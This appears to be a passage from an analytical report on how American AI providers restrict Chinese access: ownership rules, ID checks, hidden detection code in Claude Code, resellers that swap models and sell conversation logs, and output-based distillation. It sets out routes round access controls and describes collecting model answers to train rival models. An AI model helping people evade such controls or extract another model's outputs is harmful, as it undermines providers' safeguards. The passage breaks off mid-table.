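The other reading attributes shares according to control. With 60% of the votes, the Shanghai company can normally choose the holding company's directors, who cast the holding company's 55% of the votes in the Jakarta firm. On this reading, the whole 55% counts as the Shanghai company's, and the Jakarta firm fails the ownership test.

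Anthropic's announcement gives no formula, but the wording around the percentage favours the second reading. The announcement bans companies whose ownership subjects them to control from a place like China, and says this "includes" companies that meet the 50% test. The Jakarta firm is subject to control from Shanghai, so the general ban covers it even if the 50% test alone does not. Under OpenAI's and Google's published lists, the firm could buy access like any other Indonesian company.

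The multiplying reading can also bar a firm that the control reading would allow. Suppose Shanghai owns 45% of the Singapore holding company, another shareholder owns the other 55%, and Shanghai also owns 30% of the Jakarta firm directly. Shanghai's economic share of the Jakarta firm is then 30% plus 0.45 × 0.55, or about 55%, which is over the threshold. But Shanghai controls neither company, so the control reading does not bar the firm, though Anthropic could fairly point out that companies in China own most of it.

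On either reading, the terms are unclear about some arrangements. A joint venture owned equally by a Chinese and a Malaysian company is exactly 50% Chinese-owned, and Anthropic's threshold is more than 50%. The suspended US affiliates rule starts at 50%, so it would cover the venture if the Chinese partner were on the Entity List. Anthropic's percentage test also counts only ownership by companies, so a Singapore start-up owned by three founders living in Shenzhen seems to pass it. Anthropic would have to rely on the general wording about control to refuse them.

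### What the Financial Times found

In early July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies were still using Claude, ten months after the ownership ban. Ant had given employees corporate Claude accounts, accessed through an internal network connected to its Singapore entity. ByteDance did not provide access itself, but five employees told the newspaper that it let engineers expense personal Claude subscriptions. The engineers used these subscriptions through VPNs, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*.

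Other Chinese companies bought Claude on Microsoft's Azure through foreign subsidiaries. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* reports the newspaper's view that these practices broke Anthropic's terms but neither American nor Chinese law. That seems right for the subsidiaries but more doubtful for the ByteDance engineers, because China can fine people for using VPNs.

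Anthropic replied that it prohibits access from China, enforces the ban with detection systems that it keeps changing, and works with its partners to find and close accounts that violate it. It also said it is the only frontier AI company that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled companies, including their subsidiaries abroad.

A week later the newspaper reported that OpenAI and Google had confirmed they were supplying AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parents are on the Pentagon's 1260H list, which does not restrict such sales. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*, wrote that the three companies can buy America's best AI "as long as they buy it in the right country".

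OpenAI said that it blocks direct access from China but lets certain Chinese-owned companies use its tools in countries where it can apply safeguards and watch for misuse. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access", it said, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*. Google said that its services were available in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that prohibit distillation. It argued that geographic restrictions alone cannot stop distillation because sophisticated actors get round them, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups*.

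OpenAI also disclosed that in June it had suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba, whom it suspected of distillation, and had told the US government. It disclosed this only after the Financial Times contacted it, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how long those users had been collecting the models' answers or how many they kept.

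### Should owners decide?

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the most advanced models should be off limits to companies based in China regardless of the country they connect from, Il Sole 24 Ore reported. His argument makes sense if the aim is to slow rival developers, because registering a company in Singapore is cheap and a rule based on location treats that company like any other in the city. US chip controls already depend on the customer's ultimate parent as well as the place of delivery, so barring Chinese-owned companies from buying model access would align the two policies.

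Anthropic's argument about legal compulsion applies only to a subsidiary's prompts and Claude's answers, because a parent company in Shanghai that has to obey the Chinese state can hand those over but cannot hand over Claude itself. The danger is therefore in what the subsidiary does with the answers, which a rule about use already covers. The ownership rule also lets Anthropic refuse access without first catching anyone misusing them.

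OpenAI's remark about nationality does not fully answer this point, because Anthropic's rule concerns who controls an organisation. It does not stop a Chinese citizen who works for a German company from using Claude there. A better argument for OpenAI's approach is that a provider can identify a subsidiary that buys access in its own name, watch its traffic and cut it off, as OpenAI did with the Alibaba-affiliated users. If the provider turns the subsidiary away, the people who most want the model's answers may come back under false names.

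Alibaba's case allows a rough comparison of the two policies. OpenAI suspended Alibaba-affiliated users it had chosen to admit. In the same month, Anthropic, which had banned the group outright, told the US Congress that Alibaba had collected Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts. Carlini reports in *Anthropic plugs the gaps in access to Claude to stop Beijing* that Alibaba rejects the accusation. If both American companies are right, neither policy prevented distillation, but the ban forced the collectors to disguise themselves, which costs money and slows them down, while OpenAI knew whose access to suspend. This is one case, and the evidence comes from the two companies, so it can't settle much.

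Ownership is also hard to trace. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, compared the problem with the spyware trade, where companies set up subsidiaries across borders to escape any one country's controls. The Israeli company QuaDream, for example, used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers after export controls limited its sales. Investment moves between countries in the same way, which hides the real owners. The think tank wants resellers and business customers throughout the chain of sale to disclose their owners, and it suggests building on the affiliates rule.

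Despite this difficulty, a basic check on the corporate customer should have found Ant's publicly known connection to its own Singapore entity. The Jakarta firm in the example would take more work, since Anthropic would need the shareholder records of companies in two countries and would have to check them again whenever a stake changed hands. A personal subscription like those of the ByteDance engineers has no corporate owner to look up, so Anthropic has to identify the individual, and it now asks the holders of some suspicious accounts for government-issued ID.

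## Identity checks and how much they can establish

Anthropic needs to know where a customer is and who controls the organisation they work for. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) explains that Anthropic bars employees of companies registered in unsupported countries, even when the employees are in a supported one. OpenAI mostly needs only the customer's location. Both companies infer these facts from clues ranging from IP addresses, which every visitor reveals, to passports, which few users have to show.

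### What each check establishes

The weakest check looks up the IP address a request comes from. This gives the country where the user's connection reaches the public internet, which for most people is the country they are in. But an office network may route traffic from staff in several countries through one city, and a VPN can route an individual's traffic through another country.

A phone number check adds a little evidence. According to Anthropic's help page *I don't have a phone number from a supported location*, users must be physically in a supported location and have a phone number from one to log in. Receiving a code on that number proves that someone controls it, but not where the phone is or who will use the account afterwards. The check can also lock out people whom the rules allow to use Claude, such as a Chinese student who has just arrived in Paris with only a Chinese number.

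Payment cards are better evidence, because banks usually check their customers' identities. Anthropic accepts cards only from certain countries and requires the billing address to be in the country where the card was issued. This establishes that someone with a bank account in a supported country is paying. If an employer reimburses the cardholder, as ByteDance reportedly did for some engineers, the payment record shows only the cardholder.

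Providers can also use signals from a user's device and behaviour, such as the computer's time zone or the hours when an account is active. These are easy to collect but hard to interpret. A laptop set to Shanghai time may belong to someone in California whose colleagues are in Shanghai, and an account that sends requests all night may belong to a reseller or to a company running an automated job.

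A provider can ask an organisation for registration documents. A registration number confirms that a company exists and where it is incorporated. In some countries, the provider can also use it to find a public list of direct shareholders, though often not the owners behind them. The documents do not show which employees will use the account.

Photo ID with a live selfie is the strictest check either company uses. Software compares the face on the document with the selfie, so the provider learns that a real person holds the document and was present at that moment. A passport also shows nationality, but not where its holder lives. Most American states leave citizenship off driving licences, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5*.

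Suppose two engineers in Singapore, both with Chinese passports, sign up for Claude. One works for a Singaporean bank, and Anthropic's rules allow her to use it. The other is on assignment from a company in Hangzhou, and the rules bar him. Both can show a Chinese passport, a Singapore phone number and a Singapore bank card, so these checks can't distinguish them. A Canadian who worked for the Hangzhou company would look even less suspicious. Checking a person's identity also doesn't show where Claude's answers go, and when a reseller holds the account, the person who passed the check is often not the person using Claude.

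### Anthropic's photo ID checks

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for photo ID in April 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* (2026) called Claude the first major AI chatbot to require this. Anthropic requires the physical document and rejects photocopies, screenshots, digital IDs and student cards. Users may also have to take a selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number, and the person acting for it must also show ID.

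Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* tells users they may be asked to verify their identity when they try certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. That wording could cover almost anyone, but when Anthropic revised its privacy policy in June to allow for the checks, its spokesman Michael Aciman said they applied to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and gave those users a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). By October, users were getting requests after suspicious activity and sometimes as part of a spot check, according to The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации*.

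Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reported that the revised privacy policy does not apply to customers on Anthropic's Team, Enterprise and API plans. The ownership rule matters most for these customers, so enforcing it depends on the business check.

An outside company, Persona Identities, collects and holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic decides how Persona may use these records and how long it keeps them. Anthropic's staff can view the records through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but Anthropic says it keeps no copies of the images. It also says it does not train models on the records and shares them with nobody else except in response to valid legal demands.

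Techzine noted that the policy also allows the collection of a "facial geometry template", a set of facial measurements that some jurisdictions treat as biometric data. In April, Anthropic named only Persona when describing the contractual limits on using the data. It now refers to "fraud prevention partners", which makes it harder for users to know how many companies are involved.

A user whose photo is blurred or whose ID has expired can try again several times and then ask for help through a form. Anthropic's help page lists no consequence for refusing the check. According to UA.NEWS's *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts*, Techzine reported that consumers may refuse, but users may be unable to send requests until they finish the check. Being unable to send requests is much like being suspended. Even after a user passes, Anthropic can still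 ban the account for other violations.

Some users suspected that Anthropic was collecting IDs so it could obey another order like the one in June against foreign users. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer at Anthropic, said the policy change was "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout", Gizmodo reported. The checks would be a poor way to obey such an order, because many Americans would offer a driving licence, which usually doesn't prove citizenship.

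### How OpenAI verifies organisations

OpenAI introduced its Verified Organization process in April 2025, a year before Anthropic's checks. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that organisations that completed it gained access to advanced models and extra features. OpenAI now asks for business verification, identity verification or both, depending on the product.

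OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* tells companies to have ready their legal name and address, a tax or registration number, official documents and an accurate description of how they use or plan to use OpenAI's models. OpenAI may compare these with official registers and screen the company for compliance risks. For identity verification, an individual must show ID from a country OpenAI supports, plus a selfie if asked, and may verify only one account or organisation. This limit prevents one person from verifying many accounts, but it does not establish whom that person works for.

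Failing Anthropic's check can cost a user the whole account, whereas a customer who fails OpenAI's usually keeps their existing access and only misses out on something new. A mistake therefore does less harm to an honest OpenAI customer, but a dishonest one can go on collecting answers from the models already available. OpenAI may also take the harsher step of asking any user for government ID to confirm that they are eligible, and OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* allows no exceptions.

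OpenAI also accepts residence permits and employment authorisation cards. A Chinese engineer living in Germany could apparently use a German permit, even though OpenAI does not support China. A residence permit is better evidence for a location rule than a passport, because it shows where a government has allowed the person to live. Anthropic's examples of acceptable documents are passports, driving licences and national identity cards.

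### The hidden signals in Claude Code

Users can see a request for a passport, but they did not know about the code that Anthropic added to Claude Code in March 2026 to look for users in China. According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*, a Reddit user called LegitMichel777 first exposed the code and traced it to a version released on April 2, whose release notes did not mention it. In *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, Thereallo (2026) described finding the same function while inspecting the program for privacy reasons. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.

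The code ran only if a user had set Claude Code to send requests through an address other than Anthropic's, as developers sometimes do so that their company can log or budget its use. It compared that address with a hidden list of Chinese companies, AI labs and resellers, and checked whether the computer was set to the Shanghai or Urumqi time zone. It then recorded the results by making tiny changes to the punctuation of the line that gave the model the date. Anthropic could read these changes, but the user saw an ordinary date.

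LegitMichel777 called this "a fundamental violation of user trust" and pointed out that Claude Code can read a user's files and run commands, so hidden behaviour in it could do real damage. Thereallo compared the hidden code to spyware but conceded that it did nothing malicious and never ran for most users. Хакер's *Claude Code скрыто отслеживал пользователей из Китая* (2026) reported that Thereallo thought the code was best at catching ordinary developers with unusual but legitimate setups.

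Shihipar defended the China tracking code as an experiment and said the team had since built stronger protections and had been meaning to remove the code for a while. Anthropic was withdrawing it by July 1, according to Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026).

The objection was to the secrecy of Claude Code's check, since a time zone is not very private and websites read it routinely. Anthropic had a reason to keep the check secret, because resellers can prepare for one they know about. But it could have told users that Claude Code looked for signs of use from unsupported regions and kept only the list of addresses private. The secrecy also gave Alibaba grounds to ban the tool, and Alibaba recommended its own coding agent, Qoder, to staff instead, according to Business Today's *Alibaba tells employees to stop using Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

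### Why an accurate detector still flags many innocent users

Thereallo's complaint about ordinary developers applies to any detector that looks for something rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1% (10,000) belong to resellers. A detector that flags 90% of the resale accounts and 1% of the rest would flag 9,000 resale accounts and 9,900 others.

- Resale accounts flagged: 10,000 × 0.90 = 9,000
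- Ordinary accounts flagged: 990,000 × 0.01 = 9,900

Of the 18,900 flagged accounts, 9,000 (about 48%) belong to resellers. Banning every flagged account would close more honest accounts than dishonest ones, even though the detector is right about 99% of honest users. The result depends heavily on how common resale is and how often the detector wrongly flags honest users. The detector catches 90% of resale accounts in every row below.

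| Accounts that are resale | Ordinary accounts flagged | Resale accounts among those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 8% |
| 1% | 1% | 48% |
| 5% | 1% | 83% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 90% |

A second check can reduce mistaken closures. Suppose the provider asks all 18,900 flagged users for photo ID, and 80% of the resellers but only 5% of the ordinary users fail or give up. The provider then closes 7,200 resale accounts and 495 ordinary ones, so about 94% of the closures are correct. This is the argument for using photo ID as Aciman described, as a second step for accounts the company has already flagged.

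The second step also has drawbacks. In the example, 9,900 ordinary users have to choose between submitting a passport and losing their account, and 2,800 resale accounts stay open, including the 1,000 that the detector initially missed. The step works only if it separates resellers from ordinary users. If the provider failed everyone with a Chinese passport, it would close the accounts of honest Chinese users along with those of the resellers.

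### Costs to users, and the providers' reply

The average error rate also doesn't show which users are wrongly flagged more often. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 of the ordinary accounts belong to Chinese people living abroad, who may keep their computers on Shanghai time or log in while visiting family in China. If the detector flags 10% of these accounts, they make up 1,000 of the 9,900 false alarms, or about 10%, but only about 1% of the ordinary accounts.

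Anthropic's supported-regions policy does not mention nationality, but some users believe the company acts on it. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected complaints from Russians, who are subject to the same country rules as Chinese users. One was living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Claude is available. Anthropic blocked him immediately after he uploaded his Russian passport, two days after charging him for his subscription. Anthropic's security team wrote to another user, in Georgia, that its systems had detected "a large number of signals" and that staff had reviewed them, but did not identify the signals.

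Chinese users report mixed results from identity checks. One paying customer passed a review with a Chinese passport but later lost access to Claude, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*. Another passed a review on October 31, but Anthropic closed the account after a second review on November 12. Others kept using Claude after showing Chinese passports.

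These posts don't establish that the passports caused the bans. Anthropic may ask for ID because it already suspects an account, so some of these users might have lost access whatever document they showed. People who pass have less reason to post about it, though UA.NEWS mentioned reports of Russians who passed with driving licences. A few anecdotes can't show that Anthropic treats nationality as a proxy for location, but they are a good reason for the company to explain how it weighs a passport. Meduza reported that the bans also affected people who lived outside Russia but had no residence permit elsewhere, and a recent arrival or someone who moves often may have few documents besides a passport.

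All users who comply give up some privacy. SC Media reported that Persona had already drawn criticism for its data retention rules and its ties to the investor Peter Thiel. Anthropic promises not to share ID data except in response to legal demands, an exception that could matter to a Chinese dissident or a foreign journalist.

Paying customers also lose time and work. Some told EconoTimes or wrote in public posts that checks had interrupted coding projects, that they could not correct the document type they had selected, or that support pages kept redirecting them. Meduza reported that one blocked user could only export his old chats and that his appeal failed.

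Anthropic replies that "responsible" use of powerful technology starts with knowing who is using it, that it asks for the minimum it needs, and that users can appeal a wrongful ban. Aciman listed the ID checks among the company's detection systems in *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*, a WIRED article that also found the company's safeguards had often failed. By November 12, Anthropic had not published how many users it had checked or how many accounts it had closed. Without those totals and the number of successful appeals, nobody outside the company can replace the invented figures with real ones.

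## Resold access in China and the records it produces

Blocked accounts and identity checks have made American models harder to use from China, but many people there use them anyway. They commonly go through a reseller, known in China as a transfer station (中转站), that relays their requests. The reseller can keep a copy of everything its customers send and receive through it.

### How much use the restrictions have stopped

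People who use a blocked service hide their location, so the provider's records undercount them. Researchers have instead looked for traces of AI in published work.

Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, studied preprints, papers that scientists post online without waiting for a journal. They had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts and trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals, which was easier because early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". By August 2023 the classifier flagged 22.29% of preprints from China, against 11.07% from countries where OpenAI allowed ChatGPT. The first major Chinese chatbot released to the general public, Ernie Bot from the search company Baidu, opened only on August 31, so most of the flagged Chinese abstracts probably went through ChatGPT.

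Chinese scientists may have had more reason to use ChatGPT because they write papers in a foreign language, and without the block they might have used it even more. To account for language, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Over the whole period, to March 2024, use was still about 2 percentage points higher in the blocked countries, though they found no significant difference in ChatGPT's first ten weeks. The study is good evidence that the block failed to keep scientists out, but weaker evidence that it had no effect, because the comparison countries can't establish how much Chinese scientists would have used ChatGPT without it.

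The classifier also wrongly flagged between 2% and 4.5% of preprints posted before ChatGPT existed. Legal Chinese chatbots may have polished some of the abstracts from after August 2023. Scientists may be better than most people at getting around a block, and the block was weaker then, before OpenAI cut off API traffic from China and Anthropic began asking for photo ID.

A newer study, *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025), found much less use in China. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions (self-contained blocks of code) and ran it on public Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. By December 2024, AI wrote an estimated 30.1% of the functions that American programmers contributed and 11.7% of those from Chinese programmers. The share was between 21% and 25% in Germany, France and India, and 15.4% in Russia, which American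 providers also bar.

The restrictions may explain part of that gap. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that sanctions hinder coding inside firms more than use by individuals, which would fit both studies. A scientist can polish an abstract in a few minutes, but a company whose programmers use an assistant all day needs steady access. However, the estimate for China comes from samples of 2,000 programmers, and Chinese programmers also publish on Gitee, a domestic alternative to GitHub. The study counted code from any AI model, including Chinese ones, so slow adoption of AI could produce the same result. Its data also end nine months before Anthropic's ownership ban.

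Some use of Claude from China is recorded as coming from other countries. In April 2026 Singapore had the highest use of Claude per person in the world, as Qian noted, and her own VPN connection from mainland China ran through Singapore. Singapore is also rich and has many regional head offices, so nobody can say how much of its Claude use comes from China.

### Who buys, and at what price

The White House memo of April 2026 treated networks of proxy accounts as a tool that Chinese labs use to copy American models. Qian thinks this misreads a much larger market. The buyers she lists include professors, students, hobbyists, programmers, companies that send internal work through a reseller, and app makers who build Claude into their products. Small traders buy access wholesale and resell it on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. Customers pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, so they don't need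 a VPN or a foreign bank card.

Researchers are the resellers' best-documented customers because many publish their code. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, examined papers accepted at two AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 papers whose published code called a language model through an API, 21 used at least one reseller. The team then searched other public code for the same resellers' addresses and found 17 services in 187 papers. Most of the papers' authors worked in places where American providers restrict access, such as China.

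Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that bought access to Claude through Chinese resellers to run more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude wrote the messages that more than 4,700 invented personas sent to at least 25,000 people. The studio had told these people they were meeting humans.

Resellers usually charge 1 yuan for usage that costs $1 at the official price, according to Qian. At about seven yuan to the dollar, that is 14 cents, a discount of 86%, and she puts the usual range of discounts at 70% to 90%. In October, a column in ZDNet Korea, 안 (2026), in *[안광섭 AI 진테제] 중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, still reported a price of 10% of the official rate. By then, Anthropic had been asking for photo ID for six months, and the Chinese authorities had begun a sweep of resellers in August. If these measures had made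 access scarce, the price should have risen, unless resellers were making up the difference in other ways. But two press figures are weak evidence about a whole market.

The column discussed The Information's report *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, published the day before. An occupant of an ordinary office building in Haidian, Beijing's university and technology district, said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sold Chinese customers access to American models. Haidian is hardly typical of China, but the account suggests that the sweep had not driven sellers into hiding.

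Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, expects American efforts against the resale market to have little effect. Developers seeking training data are only one of its many kinds of customer, so sellers have too much money at stake to give up. Qian's account supports this. Almost nobody runs the whole business from start to finish, so when a provider shuts out one operator, another can quickly replace it. The argument applies less to Chinese police, who can detain a reseller in Shanghai.

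### Three sources of margin

Qian describes three ways a reseller can profit while charging 14 cents for a dollar's worth of Claude. Chinese developers call the business "one fish, three meals" (一鱼三吃).

Resellers first earn a markup on access that costs them less than the official price. Providers' flat monthly subscriptions give heavy users far more use than the same money would buy at pay-per-use rates. In a hypothetical case where a $200 subscription yields use worth $2,000 at pay-per-use rates, a reseller who shares it among customers at 14 cents on the dollar takes in $280 and makes $80. At 5 cents on the dollar, the reseller takes in $100 and loses $100.

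The second source is the gap between what the customer orders and what the reseller delivers. A customer who pays for Opus, one of Anthropic's stronger models, may get answers from a cheaper Claude model or a Chinese open-weight model labeled as Opus. Programmers complain of answers that seem "dumbed down" (降智), but they find it hard to prove that the model was switched. Resellers can also overstate how much a customer has used. Providers bill by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word, and the customer sees only the reseller's count.

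The third is the sale of logs, the records of what customers asked and what the model answered. Some Chinese developers have publicly told Qian's readers that cheap access merely attracts customers and the real profit comes from the logs. Qian argues that prices of 5% or 10% of the official rate depend on log sales. On the invented figures above, a reseller needs extra income at 5% but not at 14%. Some resellers also use accounts opened with stolen payment cards, which cost them almost nothing, though Qian could not establish how common these accounts are. A very low price therefore suggests, but does not prove, that a reseller sells logs.

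### What audits of resellers found

Zhang and colleagues tested three of the 17 services between September and December 2025, choosing popular ones that offered a wide range of models. They bought access to eight models from each service, for a total of 24 endpoints (each being one model sold by one service), and compared the answers with those from the official API.

One test identified the model behind each endpoint by its "fingerprint". The team sent a set of questions and compared the style of the answers with a library of known models. The test was right 96% of the time on endpoints the team had built itself. Of the resellers' 24 endpoints, 11 failed.

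| Sold as | Endpoints | Matched the named model | Matched a different American model | Matched a different Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models | 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Google models | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek models | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Of the 18 endpoints sold as American models, 7 failed, but only 3 of those appeared to be running Chinese models. The evidence for two of them is doubtful. They were sold as GPT-5 and matched GLM-4-9B, a small Zhipu model, but scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics. A model that small should have done much worse, so the fingerprint may be wrong, or the resellers may have sent only some requests to GLM-4-9B. The evidence for the third is stronger. It was sold as GPT-4o-mini at 9% above OpenAI's own price, but its answers matched a small Qwen model and it did badly at mathematics.

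In the audit's most quoted result, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of medical exam questions correctly through the official API and about 37.00% through the resellers. The fingerprint at all three services matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, although Qian cites the result as evidence of model swapping. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers served the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money.

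The audit covered only three services, which the team found through academic papers. Some charged the official price or more, so they may not resemble the cut-price resellers that Chinese programmers use. A newer study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, including cheaper services, but its sample was not specifically Chinese. All 20 had English websites and took credit cards or PayPal, and the researchers sent their requests from the United States.

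Wu and colleagues chose questions that the real models answer correctly and cheaper ones often miss. Seven of the 10 resellers that undercut the official price gave significantly different answers for at least one model, compared with two of the 10 that did not. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The worst result was a reseller's Opus 5 that answered 41% of the questions correctly, while the official one answered all of them correctly. Six of the 20 resellers failed both this round and a repeat 11 to 18 days later. The test cannot distinguish a swapped model from a real one with altered settings or instructions.

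The test can also miss substitution. In a simulation, the team replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, and the test detected this only 4% of the time. A reseller who substitutes a cheaper model for a moderate share of answers would probably pass.

Five services also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. On one question the official count was 36 tokens and a reseller's was 4,418. The team could check only one of the five against its account balance, and that service did charge for the extra tokens. An extra 4,400 tokens multiplies the price of a short question but adds little to the cost of a long coding session, where a single request may run to 100,000 tokens. An extra 60,000 would noticeably raise the cost of even a request that long.

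### Why logs of coding work are valuable

A reseller has to decrypt each request before forwarding it, because the customer's connection to the reseller and the reseller's connection to the provider are encrypted separately. The reseller can then keep a copy of the text for little more than the cost of disk space.

Suppose a programmer asks Claude why an online shop charges some customers twice. Claude reads the payment code, suggests a change, and asks to run the shop's tests. One test fails, so Claude reads the error message and tries something else, and the tests pass. The programmer accepts the fix and moves on. The log then holds the original request, the code, both attempts, every tool call, and the evidence that the second attempt worked.

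The logs are suitable for post-training because they include test results and real tasks. A developer can use the test results to keep the successful attempts and discard or label the rest, without paying an engineer to read them all. Questions and answers alone would be much less useful, because someone would still have to judge whether each answer was right. The tasks come from people with real software problems, which a lab would find hard to invent in large numbers.

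The records end when the programmer stops working, so a fix that passed its tests but broke the software a week later still looks like a success. They also usually lack the model's full reasoning, because providers hide or summarise it. Anthropic says its summaries make stolen transcripts less useful for training, but buyers still get a record of everything Claude did.

Logs can also contain a company's unpublished code, its passwords and its customers' names. Qian reports that some Chinese developers fear fraud or blackmail and have built their own relays to avoid the resellers. An outside audit can't determine whether that fear is justified for a given service because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a reseller that stores every conversation can return exactly the same answers as one that deletes them.

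### Who has sold logs, and who has bought them

In May 2026 the evidence for a trade in logs was mostly hearsay. Chinese developers said the trade existed, but Qian called systematic harvesting and sale "unverified". She did find several collections of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, with no clear account of where they came from. The collections show that such records circulate, but their owners might have produced them with ordinary accounts. The Ministry of State Security, whose interests are very different from Anthropic's, also claimed in its June warning that the trade existed.

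In September, Anthropic reported that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, had trained on transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, which it had bought from data vendors. Those people had reached Claude through intermediaries, such as apps or routing services, that recorded the conversations and sold them. Anthropic did not explain how it knew, but it also reported that SenseTime had used Claude to write the software for this work. If so, Anthropic could probably read about the purchases in SenseTime's requests to Claude.

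This is the best public evidence that a market in logs exists. But Anthropic did not give a price or quantity, name the vendors, or say whether the intermediaries were the cut-price resellers that Qian describes or ordinary apps whose owners sold their users' data.

The case against MiniMax is more circumstantial. Anthropic found that MiniMax had set up a resale service through a shell company that did not disclose the connection. The service offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic concluded that MiniMax probably created it to collect exchanges for training.

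That is plausible, but the facts also fit a simpler commercial motive. Customers in China can buy Chinese models directly, so a reseller has little reason to offer them. MiniMax also had a reason to hide its ownership whatever it did with the logs, since Anthropic bars Chinese-owned companies and forbids unapproved resale. Anthropic published no evidence that MiniMax trained on these exchanges. If Anthropic is right about the ownership, though, a developer of rival models could read every request that passed through the service.

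Nobody has published an estimate of how many resellers sell logs or how much of their income comes from it. Judging by the audits, some logs sold as an American model's work must contain another model's answers. A developer that buys "Claude" transcripts from a reseller who swaps models may be training on the output of a small Qwen or GLM model, and Alibaba or Zhipu could even buy its own model's answers. This matters less for coding logs, because a fix that passes its tests is useful whichever model wrote it.

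Resellers who swap in a cheaper model save money on each request, but they also get a less valuable log to sell. Those who earn most of their money from logs therefore have a reason to deliver the real Claude, at least for coding, and may be the ones customers find most reliable. The buyers who pay the most for logs are also the most likely to check what they are getting. Counting every resold exchange as an answer taken from an American model would overstate the loss, but the exchanges that reach serious developers are probably genuine more often than audits of ordinary resellers suggest.

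## How a model's answers become training data for another model

A developer that has collected a large number of Claude's answers, or bought them from a reseller, can train its own model on them. But the answers contain only the words Claude wrote, not how likely it was to choose other wordings. Distillation was originally a way to pass those probabilities from one model to another.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

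A language model writes one token at a time. Before each one, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i. T is the temperature, normally 1, and a higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly.

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained small networks to reproduce the probabilities a larger network gave to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. They pointed out that an image model will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but is much more likely to do so than to mistake it for a carrot. The probabilities of wrong answers therefore help the small network learn which categories are similar.

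"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested the idea on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 test errors and a small one made 146. When the researchers also trained the small network to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. After one correction for its bias against 3s, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

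For a language model, the student tries to match the teacher at every position in the text. Researchers usually measure the gap between the two as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, as *KDExplainer* (2021) does for image models:

D(P‖Q) = Σᵥ P(v) × log( P(v) / Q(v) )

P(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, Q(v) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero only when both models assign the same probability to every token.

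### What an outsider loses

Anyone can compute these probabilities for an open-weight teacher, but the provider of a closed model returns only the text. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, therefore says that the classic method is impossible through an API and that "synthetic data" describes today's practice better than "distillation".

An outsider trains the student to give a high probability to whatever the teacher wrote. For a prompt x and a written answer y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces this quantity:

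loss = −Σₜ log Q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReAD*, used this formula to train a small Llama model on a larger one's answers. It contains no P, because the outsider never sees the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the next word in a sentence about a shop that opens "from nine to" could be one of three, and compare two hypothetical students:

| Next word | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
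|---|---|---|---|
| five | 70% | 50% | 50% |
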